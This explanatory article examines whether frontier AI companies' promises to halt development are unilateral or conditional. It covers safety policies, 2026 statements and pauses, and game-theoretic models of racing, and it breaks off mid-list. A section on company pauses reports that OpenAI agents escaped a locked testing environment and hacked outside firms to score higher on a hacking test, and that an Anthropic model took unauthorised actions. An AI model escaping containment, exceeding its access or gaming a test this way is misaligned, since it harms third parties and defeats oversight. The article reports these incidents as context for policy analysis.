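# Unilateral and Conditional Commitments to Halt Frontier AI Development

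## What makes a promise to halt unilateral or conditional?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company employees have argued that these companies may need to slow or stop for a while, because models could become dangerous faster than people learn to control them. A halt would stop training or research that makes frontier models more capable, though products already in use may stay in use.

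A company or state makes a unilateral commitment when it promises to halt whatever its rivals do, and a conditional one when it promises to halt only if named rivals also halt. The difference matters because of competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. People in the field also call a promise "conditional" when it depends on a model turning out to be dangerous, and such a promise may still be unilateral.

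### What a halt would stop

The most visible part of frontier development is the large training run, in which a company uses a very large number of specialised chips, often for months, to produce a new model. Staff also do a great deal of smaller research, testing new algorithms, data and training methods to get more capability out of the same chips. AI models increasingly do some of this work, writing the code and running the experiments that lead to their successors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the things the company is trying to build. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

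A halt can cover one of these activities and not the others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026. The company's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, gives an example in which computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. On those figures, a halt that froze computing power but let algorithm research continue would still allow a threefold gain every year, or 27-fold over three years. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, so the true gain would probably be smaller, though not zero.

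A halt could also cover algorithmic research, but research is much harder to monitor or prevent than frontier training, as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Frontier training depends on large quantities of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to control it. Better algorithms also make any computing power outside the halt more potent. Including research would therefore leave fewer gaps in principle, but the halt would be harder to verify, and the parties would have to trust each other about work they can barely see.

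Pacing, unlike halting, slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland would have AI research and development pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development would resume only if those negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China.

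It can be hard to tell a short halt from pacing. A delay of a few weeks to one training run is a halt for the team that was about to start it, but over a period of years it looks like pacing. The difference depends partly on what ends the stop. A delay that ends on a set date slows development, while a stop that lasts until somebody produces evidence of safety might last a month or a decade. Carlsmith calls the simple stop "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". He expects green-lighting to be harder for several countries to run together, since they may have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether a model is safe.

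### Conditional on danger, or conditional on rivals

The best-known promises that depend on danger are if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. In his example, a model could advise a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise so well that the person had a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly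 unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

A danger trigger is the finding that sets off the halt. Advocates of writing such triggers into regulation sometimes call the result a "conditional pause". Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the dangerous capability next year can accept the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the second group expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

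The wording of the trigger matters a great deal. A promise may say "we halt once a model is shown to be dangerous" or "we halt unless a model is shown to be safe", and a developer can spend a long time unable to show either. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" in a later essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and gives an example. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a halt had depended on the same question, the "unless safe" wording would have stopped the company for that whole period, while the "once dangerous" wording would not have stopped it at all. OpenAI leaned towards the cautious reading in August 2026, when it paused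 work and slowed its coming Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as still "preliminary".

A promise to halt can also depend on what rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recommends this kind of condition for measures that would be good if every frontier company took them but costly and ineffective for one company alone. It says a company should commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will, and should explain how it could get that assurance. Explaining this is the hard part, because a company can test its own model for danger, however imperfectly, but has no in-house test for whether a competitor has stopped. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic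 finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' protections and, to a significant extent, even the capabilities of models that they use only internally.

Danger and rivals can each be a condition or not, which gives four possible promises. Take an imaginary company, Alder, with two rivals, Birch and Cedar:

- Unconditional: "We will train no model more capable than our present one."
- Danger only: "We will train no more capable model if our present one fails its weapons test."
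- Rivals only: "We will train no more capable model if Birch and Cedar stop as well."
- Danger and rivals: "We will train no more capable model if our present one fails its weapons test and Birch and Cedar stop as well."

Suppose Alder's model fails the test while Birch and Cedar carry on. Alder must halt under the unconditional promise and the danger-only promise. Under the other two, it may continue with a model it has found dangerous. If instead the model passes and both rivals stop, the rivals-only promise requires a halt and the danger-only promise does not. The danger-only promise is both conditional and unilateral, because it depends on a test result but not on what Birch or Cedar do.

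This confusion has affected real policies. Anthropic's early policy tied a pause to danger, but it also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily take the policy for a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The current version is more careful. It says Anthropic cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to its own recommendations for the industry, using two adverbs that have different meanings.

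### What a rivals condition does to a risk limit

A danger trigger on its own sets an absolute limit on risk, and adding a condition about rivals makes that limit relative. The early designs added this condition as an exit from the commitment. Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggests an "escape clause" under which a company may stop honouring its commitments if a developer not bound by them is close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and worked with him on the original idea, had already published a stricter version, which he quotes in the 2026 essay. Under that version, a developer that had passed its own limit could continue if it believed that the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and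 state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

Such clauses have a serious rationale, because the danger to the public comes from all the developers together. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the rest go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. But the clause also releases a developer from its limit just when the limit begins to hold it back. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all have the same clause and pass their limits in the same month, each can point to the other two, and all three continue under policies they wrote to prevent this. METR's requirement of a public admission is meant to make that outcome embarrassing enough to bring in governments. Karnofsky no longer expects this to work in a political climate like that of early 2026. He thinks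 that if a company invoked the clause, nobody would become concerned or do anything.

An exit clause also differs from an entry condition in what a company must do when it lacks evidence about its rivals. It would not have to halt under "we halt if we have assurance that our rivals will", but it would have to stay halted under "we halt unless a rival is about to overtake us". Whether theக second promise still binds the company depends on its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A company with a long lead can safely make that promise, and will probably be released from it as the lead shrinks.

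A few more terms apply to any promise that depends on rivals. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. For example, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Detection delay is the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties, during which the breaching party can pull ahead. Free-riding is benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. A holdout is a party that stays outside an agreement, whether to free-ride or to get better terms.

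If three developers each promise to stop only after the other two have stopped, none of them ever has to stop. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock by binding its signers only once enough of them have signed, so no one who signs early risks having to stop alone. The number or set of parties that must sign before the contract takes effect is called the participation threshold.

### Who can enforce the promise

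The same sentence about halting can be a remark in an essay or a provision in a treaty, but the two differ in who can act if the promiser continues development.

Nobody can enforce a statement of intent. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a unilateral promise with a danger condition. Anthropic alone decides whether the condition has been met, and no outsider could take it to court for deciding in its own interest.

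A published policy makes the promise public and backs it with some internal procedures. Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures. Staff can report breaches anonymously. The sanctions for breaking or weakening the promise are friction and embarrassment, which have a real but limited effect. In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing to remove the implied pause commitment, and it took him a year to succeed.

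The other parties to a contract can sue for breach, which makes it much stronger than a promise no one can enforce. But a contract helps only those who signed it, and competition law may stand in the way when the signers are competitors. A statute binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree to it, and regulators and courts enforce it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, company policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Company policy and law overlap only partly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it meets its legal duties, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). In February 2026, Karnofsky judged that lawmakers had not come close to requiring developers to pause under certain circumstances.

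A national statute also applies only within one country. If the United States ordered all its companies to halt, the halt would be joint for OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither would lose ground to the other, but unilateral between the United States and China, since only the United States would have halted. Only a treaty or a looser agreement between governments can make the halt joint between countries. The states that join a treaty mostly enforce it against one another, through pressure, sanctions or withdrawal, and each must still use domestic law to bind its companies. One treaty can include both a danger condition and a condition about rivals. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* uses a danger condition, under which the commitments would activate when red-line capabilities appear in frontier systems. Negotiators could add the rivals condition by providing that nothing takes effect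 until a stated group of countries has ratified.

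## What have AI companies promised, and on what conditions?

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have bound itself to halt if its rivals do. Anthropic has come closest, with one sentence in a June 2026 essay about what it "expects" it would do. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training during 2026, but each acted alone and for only weeks. Two of these pauses came after the company's own models had attacked outside computer systems.

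### The 2018 charter and the 2023 letter

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its charter, published in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

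Unlike later proposals, which depend on a rival's restraint, this promise depends on a rival's success. It is also very hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and the charter gives the rival no obvious way to hold OpenAI to the promise. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI, and the two companies still compete.

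In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers.

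### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

In September 2023 the leading companies began publishing policies that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The first, Anthropic's, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its progress outpaced its ability to put the necessary safeguards in place. Each of the three largest developers has also, at some point, written down what it might do if a competitor were less careful.

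In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the United States government to regulate.

OpenAI's version, in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, requires stronger evidence. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Regardless of what rivals do, if a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", OpenAI must stop further development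 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would do society little good if only one developer adopted them. It said its own adoption "may depend" on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to confirm anything about a competitor or to announce that it was not adopting a protection.

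These clauses can release a company from its safeguards when a rival is careless, but they don't oblige it to match a rival's restraint. If Google DeepMind stopped training tomorrow, for example, none of them would require OpenAI to stop too.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, whether it was ahead of its competitors or behind them, unless it invoked the exception for reckless rivals or rewrote the policy. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is ahead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. It must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic also committed to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts.

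Previously, if Anthropic trailed its competitors and had inadequate safeguards, it was in breach unless it invoked an exception, which meant making a public admission about risk. Now it has no duty to stop in that position. If it leads, the clause could hold it back for a few months at most, provided Amodei is right that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic would also have to measure its lead without knowing much about its competitors' unreleased models.

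### The question to Demis Hassabis

Campaigners have tried to get company leaders to promise to stop if everyone else does. In September 2025, Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the company, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi ended the fast without getting that statement.

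At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause, and he said he thought so. At the same meeting, Amodei said he too would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

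These answers show that neither man objected in principle to slowing or halting the race, but the answers committed no one to doing so. Hassabis was asked what he would advocate if he knew that everyone else would stop, and knowing that is the hard part.

### Anthropic's June essay and the July staff letter

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that design and train their own successors. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May. The essay also contains the closest thing to a conditional commitment that any frontier company has published. They wrote that once developers had systems for checking one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other frontier developers verifiably did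 the same.

Before Anthropic stopped, somebody would have to build the verification systems, and Anthropic says only that its research institute will help. The other developers at or near the frontier, which are in more than one country, would also have to slow or stop in a way that Anthropic could check. Even then, Anthropic could satisfy its statement by slowing down instead of pausing. And "we expect that we would" is a forecast, so if Anthropic carried on after its rivals had stopped, it could say that the forecast had been wrong.

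Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they specified none of the three. They also wrote that one laboratory could stop alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, since it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation they wanted.

Anthropic's essay asked for the world to have the option of a pause, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported it under a headline saying that the company was urging a global pause. OpenAI had taken a different line the day before, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, later summarised the company's position as being that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should set the pace of progress. On this view, OpenAI has less to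 promise because others would decide whether to halt.

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signers asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to do so themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the distinction between preparing to slow down and actually doing so, since people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter still understated the danger.

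Support for the letter was broader among senior leaders than among other employees. By one count on the evening of publication, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Musk's AI company was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI promised nothing in its endorsement. It said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if acceleration became high enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

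### September: one commitment and three endorsements

Amodei's September essay set out a three-step plan, but only the first step, in which Anthropic would let in outside evaluators, was a promise. The second, coordination among companies in democratic countries, would need the other companies to take part and, for some measures, the government to help with competition law. The third, coordination with authoritarian governments, would need those governments to take part. Amodei did not say that Anthropic would slow down by a stated amount if the others joined in.

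He did state a limit on how much the democracies should slow down by themselves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his view that they can slow only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian rivals, above all those in China. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Anthropic's revised policy applies the same reasoning to companies.

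The replies came within nine hours, on Saturday 12 September. Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though "the details need working through". None of the three named a date, an amount or a condition. Altman went furthest. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address safety. In an interview released the same day, he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

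### The halts that companies made alone

By then both companies had halted some work. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skill. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

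Neither company waited for the other. These pauses are the best evidence that a frontier developer will stop some work, to its own disadvantage, when it is worried enough about a danger. But they were short, and outsiders learned of Anthropic's only after the company had made it. They are also weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger it had not yet seen in its own systems.

Anthropic's delay in November was different in that respect. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before it trained its next generation of models. (Alignment is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend.) Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January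 as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the rest of the package:

- If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- Over recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior.
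- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

The 14-day wait is the only item that sets a rule for future models, and it is narrow. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety research and older models to improve capabilities. The company calls the wait an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on the whole industry.

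Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so small that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the proposed speed to 85. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favourably, calling it "non-negligible", and thinks the pretraining delay would matter less.

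Outsiders also cannot easily tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception on this scale. That possibility offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to risk a career to reveal it.

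### Amodei's December condition

On 6 December, six days after dismissing a pause in his second essay, Amodei was more open to the idea on X. He wrote that the American industry should not pause by itself but should join a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

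The pause would have to be "truly global" and "verifiable", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). That is close to the condition in the June essay, but in June Anthropic described what it would do if other developers stopped, while in December Amodei described what the United States should do if China stopped. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both halted while Chinese laboratories continued, the December statement would give Anthropic no reason to halt.

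Amodei thinks a more realistic outcome is a slowdown without a formal pause, which would not require democracies and China to promise each other anything. Democracies would adopt safety controls at home while export restrictions and better security held China back. China would also limit its own development, because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

### The charge that these promises are cheap

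Promising to stop if everyone else stops costs a company very little when it does not expect everyone else to stop. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, believes there is a 2 percent chance that its rivals will ever halt, and that halting would cost it $10 billion. Promising to join them has an expected cost of $200 million if Alder means to keep its word and nearly nothing if it does not. Either way, the promise earns Alder goodwill from the public, regulators and job applicants. An insincere company would therefore be happy to make the same promise, so outsiders learn little from it. Amodei's "very low" makes it easy to argue that this is true of Anthropic's promise.

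Some critics think the chance is effectively zero. In a reply to the June essay, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, argued that states and companies would not want others inspecting their most advanced technology and would have strong reasons to cheat. It added that even if the others caught a large country cheating, they could not force it to comply. The group complained that Anthropic's only answer to these problems was to promise research into them.

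Other critics question Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it published the essay. The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company seeking investors may want to look responsible but has an equally good reason not to tell them that it might stop building its main product.

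On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their proposals would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that protect the companies from competitors. Amodei had already answered that accusation in August. He said that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost (Fortune, 2026).

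The November measures are a better answer to Sacks, because Anthropic took them without a law or a matching promise from OpenAI. A six-week delay gives up a large part of its lead when competitors are only a few months behind, and moving senior researchers off capabilities work is hard to fake or quickly reverse. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts only part of this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders cannot see.

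Still, these measures show only that Anthropic will accept a modest slowdown, not that it would give up the much larger advantage of pulling far ahead while its competitors paused. The temptation to keep going would be greatest when the conditional promise came due. Favaro and Clark recognized this when they wrote that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

### What would make a promise costly to break

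A company will keep a conditional promise to stop only if breaking it would hurt the company more than getting ahead of rivals that have stopped would help it. Nothing the companies have published would make breaking a promise nearly that damaging. If Anthropic ignored its June statement, it would face embarrassment, some resignations and perhaps more difficulty with regulators, but it might gain a lead that rivals couldn't close.

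More precise wording would help, because a breach has to be identified before anyone can punish it. A company could write "we will" instead of "we expect", name the rivals whose halt would trigger its own, list the training and research it would stop, and choose an outside body to decide whether the condition had been met. It could publish these terms now, before any rival agreed to anything. A company that thinks a joint halt is unlikely gives up little by being precise, so a refusal would be some evidence that it does not want to be bound.

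The wording also matters legally. Anthropic has been a public company since 19 November 2026, and investors can sue a public company over materially false statements. American securities law gives considerable protection to forecasts with suitable warnings, and "we expect that we would" reads like a forecast. A false statement that the company has already stopped a particular training run would be much riskier, because it concerns a present fact.

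A company could also give the decision to people who gain less from continuing. Anthropic's board now only consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the board needed the Trust's consent to abandon a promise to halt, executives could no longer drop the promise by persuading the board alone. The trustees might still agree, particularly if a rival seemed close to overtaking Anthropic, but they would have to take public responsibility for the decision.

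A company could make breaking its commitment more directly costly by placing a large sum with a third party, to be forfeited on breach, or by signing a contract that let other developers claim damages. The sum would have to be enormous to matter to a company worth around $1 trillion, and a fixed penalty might be small compared with the value of being the only developer still training. A court order or a regulator's power to shut down a training run would avoid this problem, because neither would let the company continue in exchange for a payment.

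Until a company accepts terms like these, outsiders can judge its sincerity by how hard it works to bring about the condition it set. Anthropic said in June that its institute would help build the verification systems its pause depends on, and that it would publish the results of its conversations with policymakers and other AI companies. Outsiders can look at how much it spends on that work and whether it opens its own training to the first trials, since both would be difficult to fake for long.

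## Why might rivals who all prefer a joint halt keep going?

Two companies can both prefer a joint halt to a continued race and still both keep racing. Whether they do depends on whether each would halt if it knew the other was halting, and whether it would halt even if it knew the other was going to continue. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard name for each pattern of responses. The three that come up most often in arguments about AI are the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game (also known as the stag hunt) and chicken.

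### Three games

Alder and Birch, two of the imaginary companies from earlier, each choose to halt or to race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for Alder, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Birch's numbers are the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
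| Alder races, Birch halts | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Alder halts, Birch races | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if Birch halts, and 2 instead of 0 if Birch races. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and each get 2, when each could have had 4 if both had halted.

The assurance game changes only the payoff for racing alone, which is now 3, so Alder would rather halt with Birch than race while Birch halts. But if Birch races, Alder would still rather race too. Both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither Alder nor Birch gains by being the only one to switch.

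In a game of chicken, the worst outcome is that both race, as when two drivers speed towards each other and neither swerves. Alder wants to race if Birch will halt, and to halt if Birch will race. In each stable outcome, one company races and the other halts.

Axios called the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true of the assurance game. The two games differ only in whether a company would rather win alone than stop together, which the description leaves out.

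### How sure must Alder be?

Suppose Alder thinks Birch will halt with probability p. In the assurance game, halting gets Alder 4 if Birch halts and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing gets Alder 3 if Birch halts and 2 if Birch races, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Halting is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two thirds. If Alder is 60 percent sure that Birch will halt, it will race, even though it prefers a joint halt to any other outcome.

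In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Halting would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would halt, it would get 5 from racing and only 4 from halting. Building trust therefore cannot produce a halt unless something also changes the payoffs.

Trust works backwards in chicken. Halting is worth 2 + 2p and racing 5p, so Alder should halt only if p is below two thirds. The more confident it becomes that Birch will stop, the more it gains by carrying on. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted this reversal. The three, who were then at OpenAI, were asking whether competing companies would spend enough on safety, but their condition for cooperating applies to halting too. Write a for the payoff when both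 halt, b for halting alone, c for racing alone and d for both racing. In an assurance game, Alder should halt when

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Askell and colleagues used their condition to identify five things that help cooperation: more trust, and a favourable change in any of the four payoffs. In the assurance game above, a favourable one-point change to any one payoff lowers the required trust from two thirds to one half. A government could make such a change by compensating a company that halted alone (b rises from 0 to 1) or by fining one that raced alone (c falls from 3 to 2). New evidence of danger would probably lower every payoff except the one for a joint halt. Even the payoff for halting alone would fall, because a disaster that Birch caused would also harm Alder. If those three payoffs each fell by one point, the required trust would again be one half.

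They also warned that a one-time game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust early and retaliate later if they notice a breach in time.

### What an enforceable contract changes

Alder and Birch could sign a two-party assurance contract, enforceable in court, in which each agrees to halt if and only if the other does. If either refuses to sign, both remain free to do as they like.

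In the prisoner's dilemma, if Birch signs, Alder gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, because without a contract both will race. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 2 either way. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. The same holds in the assurance game. The two might have managed to halt on trust alone, in which case signing would gain Alder nothing, but it could not leave Alder worse off because 4 is the best payoff available.

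In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that breaks the contract gets 5 instead of 4, so the expected penalty has to exceed one point. In the assurance game, a company that breaks it gets 3 instead of 4 and would not want to, so the contract is only needed to assure each company that the other will stop.

An agreement that binds only if both companies sign may fail in a game of chicken. Suppose Birch signs, Alder refuses, and Birch believes that Alder will race. Birch does better by halting anyway, which gives it 2 instead of 0, and Alder then gets 5 instead of the 4 it would have got by signing. If each company expects the other to halt, both refuse to sign and both get 0. Birch could protect itself by committing, even without Alder's signature, to halt if Alder halts and race if Alder races. Alder would then be choosing between 4 and 0. But Birch would have promised to help cause the outcome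 it fears most, and Alder might well doubt that Birch would keep that promise.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested a similar contract in a simulated race. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each works either safely, at some cost, or unsafely and faster. Unsafe work carries a risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the results fall into three ranges:

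- When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, both developers do better by working unsafely.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway.
- Above 78 percent, safe work spreads without any help.

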